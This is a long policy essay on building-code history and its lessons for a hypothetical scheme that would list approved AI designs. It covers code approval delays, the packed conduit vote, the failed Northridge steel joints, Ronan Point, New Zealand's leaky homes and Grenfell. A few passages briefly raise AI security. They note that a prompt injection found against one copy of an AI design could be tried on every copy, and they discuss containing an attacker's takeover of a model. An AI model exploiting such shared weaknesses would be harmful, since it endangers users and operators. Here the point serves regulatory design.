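The best-known example of slow code approval is plastic pipe. Duke reports that plastic drain, waste and vent pipe was available for 18 years before any model-code group approved it. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, had accepted it six years before any of those groups did. Buyers paid for more expensive pipe in the meantime, but one bad case isn't enough to estimate how much codes cost in general.

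In *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, Oster and Quigley (1977) used a 1970 cross-section of local jurisdictions to examine which ones permitted each of four innovations in house construction, and when they had started to. They tried to explain the differences by the characteristics of local building firms, unions, building officials and housing demand. The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionization and the relative size of local housebuilders all affected the spread of the innovations.

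None of these is a fact about the innovation itself. Cross-sectional data can't prove that better education led officials to decide differently, but if approval had depended only on engineering, an official's schooling should not have helped to predict it. If an AI certification scheme left many separate assessors to judge equivalence, their decisions could differ in similar ways.

*Building Codes and Housing* (Listokin and Hattis, 2005) reviewed about fifty years of research and found claims that codes raise the cost of new housing by anywhere from 1% to more than 200%. The more quantitative studies found increases of 5% or less. For example, Muth and Wetzler (1976) ran a regression on new house prices and attributed no more than 2% to local codes.

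Noam's 1983 study, near the top of that range, used a survey of 1,100 communities that recorded which of 14 innovations each one banned. He weighted each ban by what it cost builders. Houses in a community that banned all 14 were worth 4.9% more than the national average. Noam also found an effect in the other direction, with places that had expensive houses tending to choose strict codes.

Larger estimates usually depend on generous assumptions. In the late 1960s, a national commission estimated the cost of the 21 excessive local requirements it encountered most often. According to Duke, the commission concluded that they would raise a manufactured-house builder's costs by 15.3%, but only if the same house had to meet all 21.

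The 5% figure has limits too. Most of these studies counted only what local governments had added to a model code, so they can't show what the model codes themselves cost. They also miss any product that nobody developed because approval looked too uncertain. The data are also old, and Listokin and Hattis complained in 2005 that the most rigorous studies described the codes of two generations earlier.

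Permission may not have been the main obstacle. Duke compared the codes in force in 162 cities in 1981 with a survey of what builders did. Almost all the codes allowed the six cost-saving techniques he examined, but builders used four of them less than 20% of the time. About two-thirds of builders used newer roof systems, which could save more than $500 a house, but only 6% spaced the studs in load-bearing walls more widely, which would have saved about $125. Duke attributes the low use to buyers' belief that the older methods were better quality. In some cases they were right, since closer studs make a stiffer wall. He could not rule out that some builders held back because they expected trouble from the local inspector.

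*Technology Review*'s *Innovation in residential construction* similarly reports that innovations in housing spread about as fast as those in other industries. It identifies union resistance as a bigger obstacle than regulation. *The Diffusion of Innovation in Home Building*, by contrast, found no sign that builders with unionized employees adopted fewer innovations. Oster and Quigley studied what officials allowed, whereas this later study looked at what builders chose, so unions may have had more influence over the rules than over the work on site.

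The most recent analysis, *Building Codes: What Are They Good For?* (2021), is by McFarlane, Li and Hollar, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. They note that construction costs have not changed significantly since the Council's international codes arrived in the early 2000s, while home prices have risen substantially, mainly because of land. That makes it hard to blame codes for expensive housing. It is weaker evidence that codes don't hold back innovation, because costs would also stay flat if the industry kept missing chances to build more cheaply.

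The largest savings in Listokin and Hattis's review come from renovation, where officials had applied rules for new buildings to old ones. A non-profit group in New Jersey had to widen a staircase that was three-quarters of an inch too narrow, although people had used it for almost a century. New Jersey adopted a separate code for existing buildings in 1998, and the state estimated that this cut renovation costs by 10 to 40%. A more comprehensive university study found only a moderate effect on the amount of renovation. A new list of AI designs would immediately create the same problem for existing products, because thousands already in use would match none of its entries.

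### One approval for thousands of places

Prescriptive rules can also help an innovation spread. ICC-ES points out that thousands of building departments can consult a single evaluation report, so a manufacturer doesn't have to start over in each town. Once a product is in the model code, it may not need a report. McFarlane and colleagues add that lenders, insurers and buyers spend less on checking a building when it follows a code they know.

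The benefit depends on everyone using the same rules. In the 1960s Kingsberry Homes made houses in factories and shipped them as panels. Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused permits in 1965 because the roofs had ⅜-inch plywood instead of the required ½-inch and the corners had fiberboard bracing. Duke recounts that the houses complied with the model codes and that Kingsberry could not justify changing its production for such a small market. Kingsberry sued and won. After extensive tests, the court found the thinner plywood equivalent to the thicker. It also accepted the fiberboard because it was stronger than one kind of bracing on the county's list, though weaker than another.

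Factory production pays only at high volume, in both Sweden and Georgia, and differing local rules divide the market. Congress removed this obstacle for American manufactured homes by putting them under a single federal code that took effect in 1976. By the late 1990s the two largest producers were each building 60,000 homes a year, a volume Listokin and Hattis consider impossible under the earlier mixture of state and local standards. Low cost also helped, as a 2,000-square-foot manufactured home cost 61% as much as a comparable house built on site.

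McFarlane and colleagues cite earlier work to suggest that differences between state and local codes may cost more than having codes at all, but they did not measure this themselves. The spread of model codes is consistent with their suggestion. About 47% of cities used one in 1964, and 97% of Duke's sample did by 1981, partly because the federal government made adoption a condition of urban-renewal money. Many places still amend the model codes they adopt. If each American state edited its own list of AI designs, a developer could face Kingsberry's problem in all fifty states.

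### The vote that steel companies packed

A company can gain more by keeping a competitor off a list of approved products when more places copy that list. The clearest example is electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. The National Electrical Code, which the private National Fire Protection Association publishes and many governments adopt with little change, permitted steel conduit. In 1980 the manufacturer Indian Head began selling conduit made of polyvinyl chloride, a plastic, which it claimed was more pliable, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit than steel. It proposed adding plastic conduit to the 1981 edition, and one of the Association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed only a majority vote at the annual meeting.

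According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a national sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

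Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which concluded that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A jury later found Allied liable under antitrust law and awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. Allied argued that because so many governments turn the code into law, it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Court rejected this defence because the Association was a private body with no official authority and some of the voters had a financial interest in the result. The Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products."

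The Court noted a scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. Later editions of the code suggest that a compromise was possible from the start. According to Duke, the 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of up to three floors, and the 1987 edition allowed it in all buildings. Indian Head waited one full cycle for approval in low buildings, where the worry about high-rise fires did not apply, and two for the rest.

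The International Code Council lets only disinterested public officials cast the final vote, a rule that would have excluded the steel companies' recruits. But companies still sit on the committees that decide which proposals reach that vote. A body that listed AI designs would need to guard against company influence both in its committees and in its final vote.

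## How have failures changed the codes, and do codes reduce damage?

The committees that decide what goes into building codes have often acted only after a disaster. After the Great Fire of 1666, Parliament required Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone. In the United States, fires in Chicago and Baltimore and an earthquake in San Francisco spurred cities to develop their codes, according to WBDG. Insurers, who paid for such losses, backed the effort, and their National Board of Fire Underwriters published a model code in 1905.

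Later, the three regional bodies that became the International Code Council wrote their own codes. According to HUD's guide, each tended to concentrate on local hazards: frost in the Northeast, hurricanes in the Southeast and earthquakes in the West. They then combined their work in the International Building Code of 2000.

Earthquake rules developed in the same way. After the 1906 earthquake, San Francisco required new buildings to resist a sideways load of 30 pounds per square foot, but by 1926 the city had cut the figure to as little as 15. The Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925 led to the first earthquake provisions in the western code, and California stopped allowing unreinforced masonry after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. *Structural Building Codes and Standards Developers Respond to Champlain Towers South Collapse* (Foreman, Estrich and Lane, 2026) describes how code writers have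 been responding to the 2021 collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida, which killed 98 people.

People who write codes this way learn little about a design until it fails. Welded steel frames went for decades without a notable failure, and Reis and Bonowitz think code writers may have mistaken the lack of bad news for proof of good performance. Their history, *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, was written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles.

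### The steel joint in the code

A steel moment frame resists sideways forces through rigid joints between its beams and columns, without diagonal braces or solid walls. In a strong earthquake, the beams should absorb energy by bending permanently near the joints without breaking, an ability called ductility. Engineers considered these frames so ductile that codes let designers plan for only a fraction of the force a severe earthquake would otherwise exert.

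The beams are I-shaped, with a flange at the top and bottom and a vertical web between them. By the mid-1970s the standard joint in California had both flanges welded to the column and the web bolted to a small plate. It was also the cheapest option, with the alternatives costing between 7% and 100% more in a 1979 price comparison.

The 1988 edition of the western regional code then made the cheapest joint the default in earthquake-resisting steel frames. An engineer who chose another joint had to prove that it would work and design it for 25% more force (Hamburger and Malley 2019, *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*).

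The evidence for the joint came from laboratory tests, in which researchers bent a beam back and forth until it failed. They measured plastic rotation, the angle through which the joint bends permanently. Engineers believed that the standard joint could manage 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree. Reis and Bonowitz review the main test programmes:

| Published | Tests | Beam depth | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
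|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 24 | 8 in | Most bent well, but some welds failed | Very reliable, but apply to other sizes with caution |
| 1972–73 | 8 | Up to 24 in | All reached 0.02 radians, but four of the five with bolted webs broke abruptly | Excellent ductility |
| 1985 | 8 | 18 in | Three exceeded 0.02 radians | Design confirmed |
| 1987–88 | 18 | 18 and 21 in | Of eight typical joints, four exceeded 0.01 radians | Adequate if well made |
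| 1993 | 8 | 21 and 24 in | One reached 0.015 radians | Design needs careful review |

The last of these papers appeared a month before the earthquake. Researchers had usually blamed the broken welds on poor workmanship in the particular specimen, which let them keep their confidence in the design. When some of these researchers suggested earlier that such workmanship might be typical, a prominent welding expert called the assumption "very much out of line". Egor Popov, who led much of the testing, later regretted that he had not been "sufficiently loudmouthed" about the joints.

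### How the buildings outgrew the tests

Before the earthquake, no one had tested a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the joints that broke had beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. The 1985 tests were for a 47-storey building in San Francisco that was to have 36-inch beams, but the researchers tested 18-inch ones.

In early frames almost every joint was rigid, so many small beams shared the load. As labor grew more expensive, builders saved money by making only a few joints rigid and using larger beams and columns there. By the late 1980s many engineers also had desktop software that could reduce a frame to the minimum the code required. The software did not analyse the joints, and engineers had little reason to do so because the code already specified the joint design.

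Depth matters because, when two beams bend through the same angle, the outer face of a 36-inch beam has to stretch four and a half times as far as that of an 8-inch beam. After the earthquake, the engineers Charles Roeder and Douglas Foutch compared 91 test results and found that deeper beams were less ductile.

The materials had changed too. In the 1960s builders adopted a faster welding process, and the welding wire they most often used with it left brittle metal in the joint. In the 1980s many mills began making steel from scrap, and their beams were often considerably stronger than the specification required. The design relied on the beam yielding before the weld broke, and a stronger beam puts more stress on the weld. The joint may therefore have lost safety margin partly because the beams got stronger, unlike Southern Pine, which lost margin because the wood got weaker.

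### Taking the joint off the list

After the Northridge earthquake of 17 January 1994, many damaged buildings looked sound from the outside, and most joints were hidden behind finishes and fireproofing. Workers returning to the unfinished Getty museum noticed cracks in joints that were still exposed. At Santa Clarita City Hall, an engineer opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head.

No welded steel frame collapsed, and the fractures caused no deaths or serious injuries. Early reports exaggerated the damage, partly because inspectors counted welding flaws that had probably been there since construction. By May 1998 the city had records of about 230 inspected buildings, 90 of which had no damage. Reis and Bonowitz estimate that about 100 buildings were truly damaged. In a few of these, more than half the joints had fractured.

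Builders in Los Angeles kept using the joint through the spring because building departments had neither the authority nor enough data to stop them. The city council granted emergency powers in July. The city and county had both suspended use of the joint by August, and the publisher of the western code withdrew the joint on 14 September, eight months after the earthquake.

Engineers then had to support each new joint design with tests. Fast-moving projects could not wait for the results, and a failed test could cost enough to end a project, so many developers switched to other kinds of frame. Hamburger and Malley say the rule made new welded steel moment frames effectively impractical. Removing the only listed joint therefore nearly banned the whole system until researchers could offer a replacement joint.

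FEMA paid for most of a $12 million research project. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2014) reports that the project included hundreds of laboratory tests and thousands of computer analyses over five years. The researchers concluded that the joint was inherently prone to fracture. The highest stress fell at its weakest point, where the beam met the column. The welder, often sitting on top of the beam, had to stop and restart the bottom weld at the web, which left defects. A steel bar under the weld, which the rules allowed builders to leave in place, hid many of those defects from inspectors.

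This work led to AISC 358, a standard that lists prequalified connections. An engineer can use a listed connection without new tests, but only within stated limits on the members it joins, such as their size and shape. These limits are based on test evidence. *Seismic Performance of US Steel Box Column Connections* (Kim, Stojadinovic and Whittaker, 2004) notes that FEMA's guidelines prequalified connections only for columns with an I-shaped cross-section. American builders also often use hollow box columns, but there were no test data for those.

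An AI list could adopt the same rule and approve a design only for the range its testers had covered, such as the number of tools and the kinds of text it reads. The regulator would also need the power to suspend an entry before anyone fully understood what had gone wrong, which Los Angeles lacked for six months. (The remarks about AI here are again inferences.)

### The tower that lost a corner

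On 16 May 1968, gas exploded in a flat on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block in east London. The gas had leaked from a faulty nut in the connection to the cooker, and the tenant ignited it when she lit a match. The explosion was too weak to burst her eardrums, according to the BBC's *Ronan Point*, but it blew out the flat's outer wall, which held up the floors above.

The floor above lost its support and fell, and the walls and floors higher up followed. Their weight then broke each floor below in turn, until the whole corner of the block had come down. Engineers call this sequence progressive collapse. Pearson and Delatte, in *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (2005), report that four people were killed and 17 injured, one of whom died later.

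Ronan Point was built of stacked factory-made concrete panels, with no frame. The walls supported the floors, so if one wall failed, its load had no other route to the ground. The joints between panels relied largely on friction, and the system was intended for buildings of only six storeys.

Anthony Greenwood, the housing minister, nevertheless told Parliament that the local authority had certified that the tower complied with the by-laws in force, according to Hansard (1968). He conceded that those requirements had been unsatisfactory and that his ministry had not appreciated the danger.

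British designers assessed such towers with a code of practice written mainly for frames of beams and columns cast on site. It did not cover how to connect panels, as the Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Structural design failures* explains. The wind code dated from 1952, when Britain was building very few tall buildings, and made no allowance for the stronger wind higher up, according to The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered*. In a passage quoted in Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), the official inquiry declined to blame the designers alone and found that they "fell victims to the belief" that a building that complied with the rules must be safe.

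The inquiry recommended enough steel at the joints to tie the panels together and a layout that would let loads take another path if one part failed. The government amended the Building Regulations to deal with progressive collapse, starting with the Building (Fifth Amendment) Regulations 1970. A UK government review lists these first among the English rules on the subject. Many other countries later adopted "robustness" provisions, which Pearson and Delatte trace directly to Ronan Point.

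Robustness rules limit how far damage can spread when some part of a building fails for a reason nobody predicted. A regulator could likewise require an AI system to contain the damage when an attacker takes over one of its models.

### Why a flaw recurs in every copy

The explosion at Ronan Point could have happened in other towers, since they had similar joints and many had gas cookers too. In August 1968 the government identified about 50 blocks that might have the same weakness in their joints, and by November it expected to check perhaps 200.

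A standard design can put the same flaw in many buildings at once. Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are 200 towers and that any design has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If each tower has its own design, about two will probably be flawed. If all 200 share one design, the expected number of flawed towers is still two, but there is a 99% chance that none is flawed and a 1% chance that all of them are.

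Sharing a design also has advantages. Two hundred owners can together afford a much more thorough analysis than one can, which should bring the 1% down. When someone finds a flaw, everyone knows which other buildings to check. These advantages depend on somebody doing the extra analysis, and at Ronan Point nobody had. Greenwood said that the National Building Agency, which could have appraised the system, had concentrated on low-rise designs because tall ones were already well tried on the Continent.

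Copies of an AI design would be more exposed than towers in one respect, because an attacker who finds a prompt injection that works on one copy can try it on all the others the same day, while a gas leak in one tower does not cause a leak in the next. Repairs might be faster, though, because a developer can update software remotely, whereas each tower needed its own engineers and steel.

### Old buildings and new rules

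A new edition of a code normally governs new construction, and existing buildings keep their approval. Otherwise every revision would force millions of owners to rebuild. So removing a flawed design from the code leaves the flaw in every building that already has it, unless the government passes a separate law.

The British response to Ronan Point began with cutting off gas, the main source of explosions, to suspect blocks. Local authorities could do this within weeks, while strengthening the joints would take far longer. In prescriptive-code terms, officials tightened the scope limits until they could repair the design. An AI regulator might do the same by withdrawing a flawed system's access to payments or outside email while its developer worked on a fix.

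Many of the towers lasted much longer than anyone involved could have expected. In 2018 the BBC reported that the researcher Hannah Brack had found at least 1,585 large-panel buildings still standing. Councils had spent heavily on strengthening them. But new checks after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 found major problems in some, and one council evacuated an estate.

Los Angeles had to decide what to do about joints that nobody could see. Owners were reluctant to look, since a building that seemed fine could turn out to need expensive repairs for which no accepted method existed. In the summer of 1994 the city's building department drafted an ordinance to make every owner of a welded steel frame inspect and repair it. Reis and Bonowitz describe how the proposal shrank:

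- The department limited it to areas where inspectors had already found serious damage, which cut the number of buildings from about 1,000 to 300.
- Under pressure from owners, it then dropped about 30 residential buildings.
- It gave owners more time to comply and removed the minimum amount of inspection.

The council passed the ordinance unanimously in February 1995, a month after an earthquake in Kobe, Japan. The ordinance excluded the downtown high-rises, where the shaking had been lighter but inspectors had also inspected little.

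Early tests suggested that simple repairs might be costly and leave the joint no better than before. A similar rule in nearby Burbank required owners only to return the building to its condition before the earthquake. The city had earlier required owners to strengthen thousands of old brick buildings, and the cost of that work fell as contractors gained experience, but the cost of repairing steel frames rose because the city had required the work before anyone had proved a standard method. In 1997 the council approved a $200 million bond issue to lend owners the money.

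Elsewhere, inspection was mostly voluntary, so damage could stay hidden for years. A six-storey building on San Francisco Bay was almost finished when the Loma Prieta earthquake struck in 1989. Nobody examined its steel frame until 1996, when inspectors found 107 damaged joints. Repairs cost about $2.5 million.

Following the code did not protect firms from lawsuits either. The owners of one damaged building in Santa Monica sued the contractor, steel fabricator, inspector and structural engineer, and later added the company that made the welding wire. The wire company settled for $6 million and the others for a combined $5.5 million. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much legal protection the defendants should have had for using a code-approved joint.

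### What surveys of damaged houses found

These cases show that codes can approve dangerous designs, but they say little about how much damage codes prevent. Reports from disaster areas are a poor guide, because investigators tend to photograph the worst wreckage. HUD's guide summarizes surveys that instead examined representative samples of houses after Hurricane Andrew, which hit south Florida in August 1992, and after the Northridge earthquake. The table gives the share of single-family detached houses with moderate or high damage:

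| Part of the house | Hurricane Andrew | Northridge earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 0% | 1.8% |
| Walls | 2% | 0% |
| Roof structure | 24% | 0% |
| Interior finish | 85% (from water) | 4.2% |

In Hurricane Andrew, the weak point was the sheathing, the wooden panels nailed across the roof frame. 64% of the houses lost at least one panel. The local code allowed builders to fasten the panels with a small nail known as a 6d, a minimum that the guide concludes was inadequate for south Florida's winds. The code also required metal straps to tie the roof frame to the walls, and these failed in fewer than 10% of houses.

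This contrast is some of the best evidence in the survey that the content of a code matters. The same builders installed the straps and the sheathing under the same inspectors, and the same storm hit both. The straps, which had to meet a strong requirement, mostly held, while the sheathing, which had a weak one, often failed. The comparison is imperfect because wind loads the two parts differently and a strap is easier to inspect than a row of nails.

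Comparing storms is less informative. When Hurricane Opal hit the Florida panhandle in 1995, fewer than 2% of houses had damaged roof sheathing. But Opal's gusts reached 100 to 115 miles per hour, compared with 160 to 165 in the area surveyed after Andrew. Wind pressure rises with the square of speed, so Andrew's was roughly two to three times as high. Trees also sheltered most of the houses in Opal's path.

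The Northridge survey results are encouraging evidence for old prescriptive rules. About 90% of the houses surveyed were built before 1971, when builders normally followed simple prescriptive requirements. Almost none had serious framing damage, and about half had no damage to interior or exterior finishes. The few with serious foundation damage were mostly on steep slopes or on ground that had cracked or liquefied.

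The surveyors found no relationship between damage and the share of the street-facing walls covered by stucco and diagonal wooden braces, which they estimated at between 30% and 60%. Earthquake theory predicts that houses with more bracing should do better. The guide recommends simpler earthquake rules partly because of this finding. The research arm of the home builders' association conducted the surveys and wrote the guide, and the association's members would save money under simpler rules. So few walls had structural damage that the comparison depended mostly on cracked stucco, which also weakens the finding. More bracing might still prevent collapse in a stronger earthquake.

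Neither survey compared houses built under a code with similar houses built without one. A better method is to compare houses of different ages in the path of the same fire or storm, because the older ones were built under older rules. The economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower did this for California's wildfire building rules and found that homes built under the stricter rules were more likely to survive. Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done found lower insured wind losses for Florida homes built under the statewide code that followed Andrew. Newer houses have had less time to decay, so researchers have to separate the effect of the rules from that of age.

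### The written rule and its enforcement

Comparisons of older and newer houses usually measure the combined effect of the written rule and its enforcement, because both apply to a house built after a code change. The surveys and investigations give a rough idea of how much each contributed.

After Hurricane Andrew, HUD's surveyors concluded that poor construction had made many problems worse but was not the main factor in the damage across all houses. The code allowed small roofing nails, so even a perfect inspector would have approved them. A better nailing rule could therefore have saved many more roofs than better enforcement alone.

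The Ronan Point inquiry blamed the design and cleared the workmanship. When workers later dismantled the tower, they found appalling workmanship at the joints. Bolts were often missing, and builders had stuffed rubbish and newspaper into cavities meant for concrete. London Museum's *Built to fail* attributes this partly to piecework pay, which rewarded speed. Careful builders would have made stronger joints, but the approved design would still have lacked the steel ties and alternative load paths that the inquiry recommended.

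The steel joints also had both problems. Inspectors in Los Angeles found badly fitted parts, oversized weld beads and other violations so often that Reis and Bonowitz do not regard them as exceptions. Many welders did not know the requirements for the process they were using, and neither did the inspectors who checked them. Ultrasonic testing, the main way to find hidden defects, was unreliable at the bottom weld, where most fractures began. A joint is a poor candidate for a list that anyone may build from if only an exceptionally careful welder can make it and an inspector cannot reliably check it.

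## Do performance-based building codes do better?

The code had approved the steel joints that cracked in Los Angeles, and the local authority had certified that Ronan Point met the by-laws. A code could avoid approving bad designs by approving no designs and stating only the result a building must achieve. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, New Zealand, Britain, Japan and Australia moved toward such codes at about the same time. New Zealand's main motive was economic. Its government expected builders to find cheaper and better methods once the law allowed alternatives to the prescribed ones.

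### From an objective down to a wall

A performance-based code starts with a general aim and works down to something a builder can buy. The table shows the usual levels, using the fire rule for the outer walls of tall buildings in England before 2018. The details come from the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building (Amendment) Regulations 2018* (2018) by MHCLG, the UK's housing ministry.

| Level | English rule for outer walls of buildings with a storey over 18 metres up |
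|---|---|
| Objective | Reasonable standards of health and safety for people in and around the building |
| Functional requirement | The walls must adequately resist the spread of fire, both over their surface and to other buildings |
| Performance criterion | The limits in a publication called BR 135 |
| Means of verification | A full-scale fire test of the cladding system, called BS 8414 |
| Deemed-to-satisfy solution | Insulation, filler and similar products of limited combustibility |

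A designer could use the listed kind of material and skip the test, or use something else that passed the test. Only the objective and the functional requirement were law, and the rest was in Approved Document B, the government's fire-safety guidance. The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026) explains that such guidance covers only common building situations. Following it is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance in England.

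The American house code has the same elements but relies mostly on its tables. Even where a code states a required result, the prescriptive rules often determine how good that result must be. WBDG notes that performance is usually judged against what a building would achieve by following the prescriptive requirements.

*Prescriptive versus Performance Codes*, a post from the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a New York Times article on factory-built housing that compares American and Swedish rules for walls. According to the article, American codes specify the thickness of the drywall (plasterboard) and the number of layers and nails. The Swedish code might require only that the wall resist fire for two hours, leaving the manufacturer to work out how and the regulator to check the engineering. Sweden can also certify a factory process that complies, whereas American builders often stop work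 to wait for an inspector. The article adds that Sweden limited wooden buildings to two storeys until it adopted its performance-based code in 1995.

Some of the blog's readers pointed out that this contrast is too sharp. The American code for larger buildings, including tall timber ones, also sets fire ratings in hours, and a drywall recipe is one way to reach such a rating. The larger difference is that a Swedish manufacturer does more of the proving itself, before production starts, which suits a factory that will make the same wall thousands of times.

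### Predicting a result that nobody can wait for

A laboratory can burn a sample wall, but nobody can test a finished tower in a severe earthquake. Structural engineers instead set a target reliability, defined by the highest probability of failure they will tolerate, and show by calculation that the design meets it.

The calculation compares two uncertain quantities: the strength of a part and the largest load it will meet during the building's life. If both follow a bell curve, the safety margin is:

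β = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of strength and load, and engineers call β the reliability index. Suppose a beam has an average strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 12, and the largest load in 50 years averages 55 units with a standard deviation of 9. Then β is 45 ÷ 15, or 3. A bell curve has 0.135% of its area more than three standard deviations below the average, so the beam has about a 1 in 740 chance of failing in 50 years, or roughly 1 in 37,000 per year.

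ASCE 7, the American standard that sets the loads for most buildings, has targets of this kind. They are stricter for hospitals than for ordinary buildings, and stricter for failures that come without warning.

Such a small probability is very hard to confirm by observation. Someone who owned a thousand of these beams would expect to wait 37 years for the first failure. The calculation also leaves out mistakes, such as builders stuffing newspaper into the joints at Ronan Point, so the true failure rate is probably higher than the target.

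For unusual buildings, engineers go further and simulate the whole structure. Taft's *Avoiding the Death Penalty in Performance-Based Design*, an article from an American law firm, cites a Los Angeles procedure for tall buildings with complex structural systems. Engineers typically build a computer model of the frame and subject it to ground motions recorded in past earthquakes, scaled to the severity expected at the site. They use several records because no two earthquakes shake a building in the same way. Then they check how far each storey leans and whether any joint bends beyond the limit found in laboratory tests. Independent engineers review the model and its assumptions before the building official decides.

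This process might not have caught the flaw in the welded steel joint. Before 1994, an engineer would have used the accepted figure for how far the joint could bend in the model, and frames would have passed even though their real joints broke after bending much less. The reviewers might well have accepted that figure too, since they would have relied on the same research.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

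New Zealand's reform took more than a decade. Builders had complained about heavy-handed regulation since the late 1970s, and an official commission reported in 1988. The Building Act followed in 1991, and the new code came into force on 1 January 1993. Designers could use "alternative solutions" if comparisons, tests or expert advice showed that they met the code. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve and inspect buildings.

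Layton explains that from the mid-1990s buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses, which fitted more floor area on expensive city plots. These had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and their balconies gave water more places to enter. Builders covered the timber frame with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene, commonly with no cavity behind it for water to drain through. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks and joints. Trapped water then rotted the frame.

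PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes, with a total repair bill of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, say that many people regard the episode as a classic example of how not to regulate by performance. But the repair bill doesn't measure the reform's net cost. Layton, an economist, points out that the same sum in 1991 prices is only NZ$5.6 billion, and that a fair comparison would also discount repairs that came many years later, leave out leaks that would have happened under the old rules, and subtract whatever the new rules saved on other buildings. He thinks it "not totally inconceivable" that the reform did more good than harm. The country may have had a sound reason to change its rules but changed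 them badly.

*Weathertight homes*, a case study by MBIE, the New Zealand ministry that now oversees building, describes a "perfect storm" in which the new code coincided with the end of the apprenticeship system, the fashion for Mediterranean-style houses and a building boom. The NZ Herald adds that authorities in other countries had accredited some of the new claddings, which performed badly in New Zealand's weather.

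An article in Building Today, a New Zealand trade magazine, goes further in defending the code: "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code." According to the article, the listed solutions were meant only for simple buildings. The original solution for outer walls nominally covered three types of cladding and did not effectively cover windows. The code's writers assumed that architects would use their own skill to meet the performance requirement for anything more ambitious.

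The claim about compliance is nearly true by definition. If a code requires walls to keep water out, any wall that lets in damaging amounts of water has broken it. Such a requirement cannot turn out to be wrong in the way the span table for Southern Pine did. This does little for homeowners, who needed someone who could recognise a bad wall before it rotted. The assumption about architects' skill was also wrong for thousands of houses.

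It was unclear whose job it was to recognise one. A government review in 2009, after a newer Act had come into force, found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the code, while builders thought the approving authority was. Owners who sued often found that the other parties had gone out of business or disappeared. The courts could make any negligent party cover the shares of those who couldn't pay, so councils, which can raise taxes, were often left to pay as the "last person standing". One council, North Shore City, tried to pass some of the blame to the national regulator. *The BIA and leaky buildings* recounts that the regulator had found no fault with the council's inspection processes in 1995, then strongly criticised the same practices in 2003. The Supreme Court, in a split decision, left the regulator with little or no liability. The political scientist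 Peter May had argued in 2003 that weak accountability was central to the failure.

News of the leaks also spread slowly. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the system for leaving the work to local authorities with weak feedback loops, and for relying too heavily on insurance and lawsuits to identify the main causes of leaks. Mumford, who has studied the episode at length, asks whether officials would have had early warning if they had treated the 1991 regime as an experiment.

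The government replaced the regime in 2004. According to Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the new regime is more conservative but still performance-based. Private organisations may still apply to approve buildings, but when Layton wrote, 69 councils had the necessary accreditation and no private organisation did. The central government and participating councils later each offered to pay a quarter of an owner's approved repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them.

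### Grenfell Tower and the return of a prescriptive rule

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with a plastic core between two thin aluminium sheets. The public inquiry found that the plastic cores were the main reason the flames spread so quickly. It also found that the outer walls did not meet the functional requirement to resist the spread of fire, so Grenfell, like the leaking houses but unlike Ronan Point, did not comply with the rules that applied to it.

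However, the rules were hard to follow. The inquiry's final report in September 2024 found the statutory guidance unclear and inadequately maintained, according to MHCLG's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026). For example, the listed solution in the table above required any "filler material" to be of limited combustibility. After the fire, officials maintained that "filler material" included the core of a cladding panel, but many people in the industry had not read it that way.

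The performance route was no more reliable. The inquiry found that manufacturers of cladding and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled customers about the results. A designer could also avoid testing a wall by commissioning an assessment, in which a consultant argued from tests on other walls that this one would pass. According to guidance clarified in 2019 and quoted by the Building Safety Regulator, small differences in fixings, joints or air gaps might significantly affect how a wall burns. Engineers had similarly relied on tests of 18-inch steel beams when they built with 36-inch ones.

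The inquiry also found that many of the professionals involved lacked the necessary competence, and that fragmented regulation had left responsibilities unclear.

The government responded with a ban, after an eight-week consultation in the summer of 2018 in which 69% of the 460 responses were in favour. From 21 December 2018, builders working on the outer walls of blocks of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing in England with a storey at least 18 metres up could use only materials in the top European fire classes. *Building (Amendment) Regulations 2018*, the government's page of answers to common questions, lists these classes as A1, for noncombustible materials, and A2-s1, d0, for materials that barely burn, give off little smoke and shed no flaming droplets. The government later extended the ban to hotels, hostels and boarding houses.

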